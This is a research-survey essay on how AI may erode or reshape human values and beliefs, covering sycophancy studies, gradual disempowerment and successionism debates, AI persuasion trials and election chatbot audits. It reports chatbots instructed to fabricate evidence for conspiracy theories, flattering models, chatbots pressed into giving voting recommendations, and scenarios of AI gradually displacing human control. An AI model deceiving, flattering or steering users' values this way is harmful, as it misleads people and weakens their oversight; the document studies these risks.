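Longer studies have measured other outcomes, including well-being and loneliness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It links continued AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but only 439 of the original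 1,182 participants took the second survey. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports both effects among regular ChatGPT users whom researchers kept away from AI assistants with a browser extension.

If people see less of each other, they may learn fewer of their values from each other, but none of these three studies tested that. There is good evidence that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments can do so for a couple of weeks, but almost none about how years of ordinary use affect people's values.

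### Values that put their holders at a disadvantage

Values can disappear from a society without anyone changing their mind. During the Xhosa famine, people who had stopped sharing food did better than people who still shared it. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes a general argument of this kind. It argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has produced minds and civilization.

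He first argues that our own history is weak evidence of how well evolution usually turns out. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others and see a history of success. And if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that made it so could still change.

A trait can be good without being evolutionarily fit. People enjoy humor, music, friendship and play for their own sake, and the tendency to enjoy them helped our ancestors, or at least did not hold them back, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. Bostrom thinks people already don't behave as selection would favor, since anyone who just wanted as many descendants as possible would be donating to sperm or egg banks. They can live this way because humans reproduce slowly and the economy has grown faster than the population. Minds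 running on computers could copy themselves in days, which would quickly bring back strong selection.

Bostrom describes two ways this could end. In one, people who have moved their minds onto computers begin hiring modules to replace their own abilities, first for arithmetic, then for language, and then for personal decisions. Those who prefer to do their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious, but competition rewards endless dull labor, which crowds out everything they might have enjoyed.

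He considers the hope that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, because advanced minds could demonstrate their abilities more efficiently by having an auditor certify them. Some showing off is also worthless in itself, such as competing to destroy one's own property.

People who keep the old pleasures could end up with a small share of the world's wealth without dying out. Suppose they start with 90 percent of it, and their wealth grows by 4 percent a year because they spend some of it on enjoying life. The rest belongs to people who reinvest everything, and it grows by 5 percent a year. After a century the reinvestors own 22 percent, and after five centuries they own 93 percent. The people who enjoy themselves still become about 50 times richer in the first century. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most of the world's resources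 would end up serving no worthwhile purpose.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people could preserve what they love simply by spending their own money on it. More productive rivals might steal their property or get the laws changed. Each person might leave the preservation of a good way of life to everybody else. And their values, or their children's, might change. A culture that slowly converts people could do much more damage than competition alone. In the example, if one in a hundred of the people who enjoy life became reinvestors every year and took their wealth with them, the reinvestors would own about 80 percent after a century, instead of the 22 percent they would own from the difference in growth alone.

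Bostrom's remedy is to change which behavior succeeds. Preventing ruthless competitors from ever arising would mean freezing society, and some people would already make ruthless choices if they could. A government could instead tax the reinvestors until their wealth grew no faster than anyone else's. But a country with that tax would fall behind a country without it, so selection would resume between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself.

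He doesn't predict that any of this will happen, and says there is no strong reason to think that evolution would or would not take such a course if left alone. Much of his argument depends on minds that can copy themselves.

### Value erosion without copied minds

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this argument about present-day companies and governments. Dafoe (2022), a handbook chapter on AI governance, starts from the familiar worry that rivals in a race will neglect safety. The same reasoning applies to anything people care about. Whenever the stakes are high and keeping it makes a competitor perform worse, competitors will feel pressure to give it up. Dafoe calls this *value erosion*, using the term more narrowly than this report has so far, to cover only losses through competition.

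Dafoe's examples include privacy and economic equality. When Mark Zuckerberg prepared to testify to Congress, his notes included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a later interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition forces people through it.

One objection is that technology and competition have made life much better over the past two centuries. Dafoe replies that earlier revolutions, such as the invention of farming, did not clearly improve people's lives. Industrial machines needed workers, and modern economies did best when those workers were educated and free, so a state that treated its people well became richer and stronger. AI could end that advantage if it makes human labor less valuable and governments less dependent on their citizens' support.

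Competition can also protect values. Carmakers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. Dafoe's mechanism applies only to values that customers can't see, won't pay for, or have to give up to keep pace with a rival. He is unsure whether it helps that the process is slow. People have more time to notice and agree on a response than they would in a sudden catastrophe, but a slow problem may never get enough attention.

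Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, that modern cultures are drifting because they face too little selection. Both worries can be justified, because selection removes values that ruin the people who hold them and also values that only put them at a disadvantage.

### Ideas that make the loss feel right

People who give something up under pressure usually want a reason to feel good about it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that this desire will help certain ideologies spread, above all successionism.

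His argument begins with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI have heard that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may soon do better at everything they are proud of, or dread the future, or want to be on the winning side. Most have learned to expect good things from technology. A story that removes this tension will be attractive whether or not it is true. Successionism removes it by presenting humanity's replacement as an achievement and the builders as heroes.

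People already express ideas that could form such a story. Kulveit quotes some who describe humans as dumb apes or AI systems as our children, and others who use the language of civil rights to call a preference for humans bigotry. Some present the outcome as historically inevitable. AI personas that claim to be conscious could add to these ideas.

Explaining why an idea is comforting doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but says he is setting aside whether these ideologies are true. His method would work equally well on successionism's opponents, since the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too. He relies on quotations, but a survey would be more convincing. Since he expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, it could check whether successionism is more common among them than among similar people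 in other jobs.

In the discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit listed other ideas that might persuade people to give up what they have. They might decide to "merge" with AI and end up almost entirely under its control, or agree to move their minds onto computers without a clear idea of what would follow. Followers of an ideology might claim to have solved morality and ask for sacrifices that serve a fairly arbitrary goal. In every case, including the pleasure machines and protective restrictions mentioned at the beginning, people would probably say they were doing what they wanted.

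### By what standard is a change a loss?

Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but they may experience a change in culture as just a change of taste. Calling the change a loss requires a standard other than how people feel afterward.

We could call a change in values a loss if people would reject it on reflection, but their answer may depend on whether we ask before or after the change. Someone who has stopped caring about privacy will approve of having stopped, though her younger self would have been appalled. If we side with her younger self, we can call the change a loss, but we would also have to call much moral progress a loss, since many people who grew up with slavery would have rejected the values of their great-grandchildren.

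*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that the usual methods for aligning AI assume people's preferences stay fixed. The paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making decisions over time, so that preferences can change and the AI can influence them.

Suppose a woman enjoys documentaries at 6 out of 10 and celebrity gossip at 3. If an AI system shows her nothing but gossip for a month, her taste changes, and from then on she enjoys gossip at 9. Her monthly scores add up to 72 for a year of documentaries (12 × 6) and 102 for a year of gossip (3 + 11 × 9), so a system that maximizes her enjoyment will change her taste. Judged by her original taste, the year of gossip scores only 36 (12 × 3), which favors documentaries. But the same test would count against piano practice, which could have exactly the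 same numbers, with a dull first month and great pleasure afterward, and most people would be glad that somebody had pushed them through it.

The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful, so the paper suggests that there may be no simple solution.

The piano and the gossip may differ in how the change came about. If the woman took up the piano knowing that her tastes would change, she chose the process, but nobody told her what the gossip was for. By this standard, the chatbot with secret instructions did something wrong even when it made people's judgments wiser. The two chatbots that argued from moral theories are harder to judge. They gave reasons, as a philosophy teacher would. But a teacher's students will meet other teachers, while a single company's choice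 of theory could reach hundreds of millions of people.

This standard also deals well with competition. If people give up leisure only because those who keep it go bankrupt, they have not been persuaded of anything. Kulveit similarly distinguishes a wiser humanity that decides, after long reflection, to hand over some power from one that hands it over because competition left no choice. But applied strictly, the standard would make nearly all values suspect, because nobody chooses their own upbringing.

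We can judge a change in values partly by its effect on human welfare, which depends less on what people have come to want. Starvation was bad for the Xhosa whatever they believed, and researchers can measure loneliness without asking anyone to judge their own culture. Subtler cases are harder. Whether a machine that produces constant pleasure is good for its users depends on whether welfare consists of pleasure alone or also includes real friendships and achievements, and people's views on that come partly from their culture. A society that bans one risky activity after another could have excellent health statistics and very little freedom.

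The standards agree on some cases, such as Bostrom's world without consciousness. Few people would choose that world, competition would have forced it on them, and nobody would be left to benefit. A doctrine that claims to have solved morality is suspect under the first standard whatever its content, because it gives its followers a reason to stop reflecting. Where the standards disagree, it matters whether people can change their minds later. Someone can give up gossip, but if humanity hands everything to AI systems, it may be unable to take it back. Kulveit makes this point against successionism, arguing that people understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them for good.

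### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems could become far more powerful than humans and still trade with them to the benefit of both. In a January 2025 online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he compared humanity to the European aristocracy. Aristocrats lost much of their power through the Industrial Revolution, but many of them went on living well, and most other people gained enormously. Barnett also thinks the interests of AI systems count if they can have experiences. He sees the line between biological and silicon minds as arbitrary, and compares AI systems that peacefully pursue their own goals to children who grow up and become independent.

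Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retirees do. He argued that the law would protect them, just as it now protects each individual from the rest of society, which could easily overpower them. Turner was not convinced, because he doubted that chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also expected AI systems to earn higher returns on their capital than people do, and so to end up owning all capital.

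In the earlier example of the reinvestors, the slower group's share shrinks toward nothing while its members become many times richer, which suggests that both men could be right about the money. Those members would be in trouble if they had to bid against much richer owners for something scarce, such as land or energy, or if those owners stopped respecting their property. Retirees also live among people who have a reason to keep the rules in place because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems may have no such reason.

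Barnett's comparison also concerns power and wealth more than values. Aristocrats who lost their influence could still judge for themselves whether they were living well. If AI systems also shaped what people wanted, people's contentment would be weaker evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

Barnett and Bostrom both think it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Bostrom fears a future in which the machines that win have no experiences, or only miserable ones, while Barnett considers a flourishing AI civilization a credible possibility. Their disagreement is therefore partly factual, about what kinds of minds competition would favor. Kulveit has a different objection, which would apply even if the machines were happy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, and he doubts that anyone could take it from them except by force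 or trickery.

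## Could AI bring people's beliefs closer to reality?

Several writers argued in 2026 that AI will make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make a population's views of the world diverge from media that make them converge. Printing made views diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare contradictory texts. Social media does the same by showing each person a different feed. Network television made views converge, because at dinnertime in the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American televisions in use showed one of three very similar newscasts.

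Matthews thinks chatbots will work more like television. Companies train them on much the same text, and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user gives everyone roughly the same answer. His main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on Musk's social network X often ask it to settle arguments. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of Musk's followers. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

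The British philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, but that large language models (LLMs) "are a technocratising force. They shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* summarizes some of his reasons. A chatbot can apply encyclopedic knowledge to one person's specific question, which no human expert has time to do, and it doesn't talk down to people. Someone who would never read a report on vaccine safety might spend twenty minutes asking a chatbot about a cousin's bad reaction.

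In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the Financial Times using tens of thousands of survey answers about politics and society. He found that all the most widely used chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called his methods "at best, questionable." Even if he is right about the direction, survey answers can't show how much real users' views change or whether the change lasts.

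Bringing people's beliefs closer together also doesn't make those beliefs accurate. Matthews concedes this about television, and recalls that CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation. He also worries about sycophancy, though he suspects that it produces delusions only in a minority of users after very long conversations. The best evidence for his side comes from experiments that measured accuracy, such as the 2025 British study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* explains that the researchers wanted to know whether fears about biased or invented answers were justified. Their result is reassuring, but chatbots did no better than the search engines people already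 had.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, was published in *Science* in 2024. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with a chatbot, which tailored its arguments to each person. According to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found that 99 percent of a sample of the chatbot's arguments were true. A 20 percent fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so a typical believer would have become less sure without giving up the theory. That is still a large change for one conversation, because people seldom abandon these beliefs.

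The researchers later studied why the chatbot worked, since people might have given way to it only because it was patient and friendly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) analyzed what the chatbot had written and asked participants what had changed their minds. Larger reductions in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This fits the optimists' case because it suggests that people were responding to evidence.

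The method also works on newer theories, before much evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views about a recent event. One involved 472 people in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other involved 1,042 people after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Those who discussed their views with a chatbot ended up believing them less than people who read a fact sheet or talked to a chatbot about something else. One to two months later, some analyses, but not all, still found less belief in other conspiracy theories.

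In all these trials, researchers chose what the chatbot would argue and participants had agreed to talk to it. Outside a study, a person who thinks the moon landing was faked may never start such a conversation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. It argues that most people will go on following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. If so, both AI propaganda and AI that corrects mistakes would have less effect than people expect.

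### Fact-checkers and mediators

People who ask Grok about a post start the conversation themselves, so their exchanges come closer to showing what happens outside a laboratory. Chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit before the US midterm elections, put misleading claims to several chatbots, and none affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Spark hedged in 22 percent of its answers, and Gemini in 18 percent.

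Chatbots do worse with pictures and recordings, which people on X often argue about. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

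Chatbots can also be slow to recognize a new lie. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI and had links to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A chatbot may have no rebuttals to draw on when a lie is only a day old, unlike lies about the moon landing, which people have been rebutting for fifty years.

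AI can also change how people deal with one another. Scientific American reports on a browser tool that uses AI to alter people's social media feeds. It reduced polarization and affected how much sadness and anger people felt while scrolling, but nobody knows yet whether the effects last. In a 2024 paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to act as a mediator. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a statement they might all accept, then revised it in response to their criticism. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. But the model was meant to produce statements the group would endorse, and a group that shares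 a mistake could endorse a false one.

### What happens when the aim is to mislead

If chatbots change people's minds by giving them facts, invented facts might work just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

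One participant began with a belief rating of 49 for the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supplied made-up evidence, and the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third added an instruction to argue only with accurate information. The fourth used newer models with their usual safeguards, but the researchers told them they could invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief.

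| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it did have one among the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Ordinary safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, but the GPT-5.2 result shows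 that a developer can build a powerful model that resists this kind of misuse.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to mislead by about two thirds. In 15 percent of the conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing true facts and ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still raised belief by selecting and arranging claims that were individually mostly accurate, much like the simulated chatbot that could choose which facts about vaccines to mention.

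Participants in the first two experiments rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and its arguments as stronger. If that held in general, users would favor chatbots that mislead them. But the early result is uncertain, because the chatbot that argued against the theory had a small advantage in the researchers' pooled analysis of all four experiments.

The fourth experiment measured whether people would pass the belief on, which is closer to the argument about selection. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After people heard arguments against the theory, the share willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After they heard arguments for it, the share willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 points with any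 of the models. None of these increases was statistically significant, so people seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

In cultural evolution terms, a false belief that a chatbot plants may have low fitness, since the people who adopt it don't spread it. This finding is the best experimental evidence against the scenario's claim about beliefs, but the posts were hypothetical and the participants were already unsure of their theories. It would also matter much less if AI systems did most of the posting.

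### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them toward one side, and rated their agreement again. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

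Giving the models information about the participant added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by learning each person's weaknesses. Moral appeals did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. An instruction to offer facts and evidence did best, adding 2.3 points, which agrees with the research on conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems can beat experienced human persuaders in written debate. The persuasiveness of facts helps explain this, since no human can produce so many relevant facts so fast.

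Unfortunately, the models were less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate. Without the instruction about facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation, and 78 percent were accurate. With the instruction, it made more than 25, but only 62 percent were accurate. The user therefore heard roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false.

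The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce a lot of evidence probably makes false claims because it runs out of good evidence. This is somewhat hopeful, because a developer could remove the falsehoods without losing anything users respond to.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a model to predict which answers would change people's minds, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate answers at every turn of the conversation. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though the researchers had not asked for less accuracy. The method also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of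 GPT-4o.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The March version came from the same update that preceded the surge in spiral personas. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they can't say what caused the change. But a change this large in a popular chatbot matters more than the difference between most of the instructions they tried.

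In the trials, people had to keep talking to take part. Hackenburg and his co-authors doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a machine, so their figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve.

### What chatbots told American voters

Researchers used the 2026 midterms to check chatbots on questions with definite answers. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled voters, for example into missing a deadline.

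Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. On these questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its developer interface. The researchers said they had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time in Spanish, compared with 14 percent in English.

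Other checks found fewer errors. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that answers were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time in an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University. *AI and Elections* (States United Democracy Center, 2026) found errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of those from Google's AI in late 2025, but none in either's answers in early 2026. The later answers were often incomplete, however, and didn't always direct people to the official website. The fall to zero doesn't conflict with the October results, because the studies used different questions and chatbots, but it shows how quickly companies can improve on something that others measure.

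NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. McQue's NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports this test along with the October figures, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the test. Every chatbot declined to recommend candidates at first, but after two or three more prompts, such as saying that the voter was "in a hurry," all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic said such requests made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September.

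Few people relied on chatbots for election information in any case. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election.

### What decides the direction?

The same model can lead people toward the truth or away from it, depending on its instructions, so it matters who writes them. Matthews finds it reassuring that Grok didn't adopt Musk's politics, but Grok's training text only determined what it said by default. When Costello and colleagues told Grok 4 to promote conspiracy theories, 82 percent of its claims were false. Political campaigns also give chatbots instructions. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the chatbots they now run may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't stand behind.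 Other campaigns instead publish material that they hope existing chatbots will repeat.

Conditions for accurate AI answers are close to their best on voting deadlines, because officials publish the right answer, outsiders can test thousands of replies, and the news media report on companies that do badly. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Advice about how strictly to raise a child can't be tested in the same way. The trials on conspiracy theories also covered a subject where accuracy is relatively easy to check, since fact-checking rated 91 percent of the theories in one set of experiments as false. There is little comparable evidence on questions where experts disagree or results take decades to appear.

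People also need other sources to check a chatbot's claims against. The participants who came to believe in chemtrails or a faked moon landing recovered because they learned in a second conversation which claims were false. In ordinary life, that correction might come from a newspaper, a relative or a different chatbot. Chatbots also depend on news outlets. In the seven-chatbot study, 17 percent of all citations went to local and regional outlets and another 11 percent to national ones. If readers stop visiting those outlets because a chatbot has already summarized their stories, the outlets may not be able to afford the reporting that keeps the chatbots accurate.

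AI systems may make people's beliefs more accurate now, but that gain may not last if long-run selection changes how the systems behave. Suppose 40 percent of a country holds some false belief, and every year other influences win over 2 percent of the people who don't hold it. If AI systems talk a fifth of the believers out of it once, the share drops to 32 percent but returns to 40 in a little over six years. If they persuade a fifth of the remaining believers every year, the share levels off near 9 percent. But if competition for users slowly makes the systems more agreeable, until they change the minds of only 1 percent of believers a year, the share climbs toward 67 percent.

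So only a lasting gain would be an answer. The trials show that AI can make the kind of correction in the second case, which counts against any claim that AI must favor falsehood. They can't show whether it will keep correcting people, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's aim, and Kulveit and his co-authors predict that competition will change that aim. The experiment that selected answers for persuasiveness gives their prediction a little support. GPT-5.2's refusal to mislead is evidence against it, since OpenAI faces as much competition as anyone and released the model anyway.

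## Would people notice the drift, and could they stop it?

AI will keep correcting people's beliefs only if somebody still wants it to. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks people would want this and be able to get it. In 2025 he posted his rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment* as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit replied in the comments with equally rough notes. They disagree about whether people who still had money, votes and truthful AI would let their culture go wrong.

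Davidson agrees that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could end that need. But he thinks people's money would limit the damage. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and shares, and AI could invest for them as well as anyone. If AI systems earned wages, they would save little, because anyone could build more computers and run more copies until pay fell to the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything left over. AI would make most culture, but people would pay for it, so it would have to suit them.

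He adds that people copy those who are visibly doing well, that truthful AI would warn them of trouble, and that they could deal with a slow problem as it appeared. He expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few people, but doubts that those people would lose control too, unless AI systems were misaligned.

Some of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the danger doesn't depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He would concede the point if it meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson replied that even with the weaker meaning, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so a shared definition would not settle the dispute.

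### Does whoever pays decide what culture people get?

Kulveit's main objection is that people get many of their preferences from culture. Whoever makes most of the culture can change what consumers want, which economists usually take as given. He mentions anonymous accounts that post about American right-wing politics, run by people in India and Pakistan who live mainly on what the posts earn. He says these accounts affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

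Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences. Another commenter, filling in for Kulveit, asked why people already produce clickbait. The shareholders of a clickbait company want it to make money, and if it published something more wholesome, its competitors would take its readers. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point about short videos in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Viewers may regret the time they spend on them and producers know what they are making, but longer educational videos get fewer views. Even if every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, they would still have an incentive to make whatever gets more views.

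Kulveit has the stronger argument here. The woman in the earlier example, whose taste had moved from documentaries to gossip, would have spent her own money on gossip and so helped pay for more of it. But he has shown only that culture can change demand, not that the change will be for the worse. Davidson points out that people have strong instincts against dying, so a creed of human extinction would struggle to attract followers, however many AI systems promoted it. That seems right about extinction, but people have no comparable instinct against losing a little privacy each year or believing a pleasant falsehood about tariffs.

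Kulveit also doubts that owning things would keep people in control of them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what it collected and could spend the proceeds, but now he has almost no say in either. One reader objected that English kings noticed they were losing their powers. Charles I was executed, his son James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. This is a good objection to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, but the kings still lost their power.

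### Do people copy those who flourish?

Davidson thinks AI already exploits people's weaknesses, and gives TikTok as an example. He expects the victims to do visibly badly and lose status and money, while people who choose culture that is good for them get ahead. Others, including later generations, would then copy those who succeed. He says this argument is not conclusive.

Kulveit thinks this argument proves too much, because by his account Musk holds ideas that are bad for his own well-being and is still the richest man in the world. Davidson suggested that these ideas had probably reduced Musk's influence somewhat, and that a habit that kept him constantly on his phone would not catch on. This answer narrows the original claim to habits that reduce a person's wealth or standing. Copying successful people weeds those out, but it does little about habits that make a successful person lonely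 or misinformed, because other people still see the success.

Whether people can stop a harmful habit from spreading also depends on how soon the damage appears. Suppose 1 percent of people take up a new habit, and their number doubles every three years. If the habit ruins them within two years, only about 1.6 percent of people will have it when the damage becomes obvious, and the rest can avoid it. If the damage takes twenty years to appear and nothing slows the spread, practically everyone will have the habit by then, and there will be almost no one without it to copy.

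Davidson had another reason to doubt very large changes in culture. Such changes often happen because an older generation dies, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they retire and lose touch with the people who make culture. Kulveit and his co-authors expect nearly everyone to end up in roughly that position.

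### Would truthful AI sound the alarm?

Davidson's argument relies heavily on advice from AI. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where events were heading, and they would have every reason to do so. There would be few enough of them to reach an agreement, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could later punish anyone who broke it. Davidson also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, whereas a coup may be impossible to undo by the time people notice it. He would therefore leave most work on the gradual problem until people understand it better and have stronger AI to help.

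Duvenaud calls good advice the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. First, people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with a world war, where each side's precautions alarm the other. Second, governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. A government that rightly bans AI from helping people make bombs might also ban it from helping them organize a very effective protest. It might keep the unrestricted systems for itself and leave everyone else with what he calls "hobbled civilian versions."

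Other readers doubted that leaders would listen, and one asked why politicians regularly choose bad advisers now. Davidson found this a useful point and answered that AI advisers might well fail to warn people about a future much poorer than it could have been, but would be less likely to miss one in which everybody died. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some people would understand the warning and still accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take full control afterward. Each such deal would put pressure on others to make one, because anyone who refused would fall behind in the meantime. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the gains.

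Davidson himself gives the most damaging reply to his argument. He tried to construct a version of the scenario in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses control. In it, AI companies know how to build truthful AI but stop selling it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. States prefer AI that justifies what they are doing to compete. The companies don't want to admit, even internally, that their products are less than truthful, so their owners and employees lack an honest adviser too. A few people still have one, but they hold less than 1 percent of the world's wealth, the majority outvotes them, and everyone else hears their warnings as insults.

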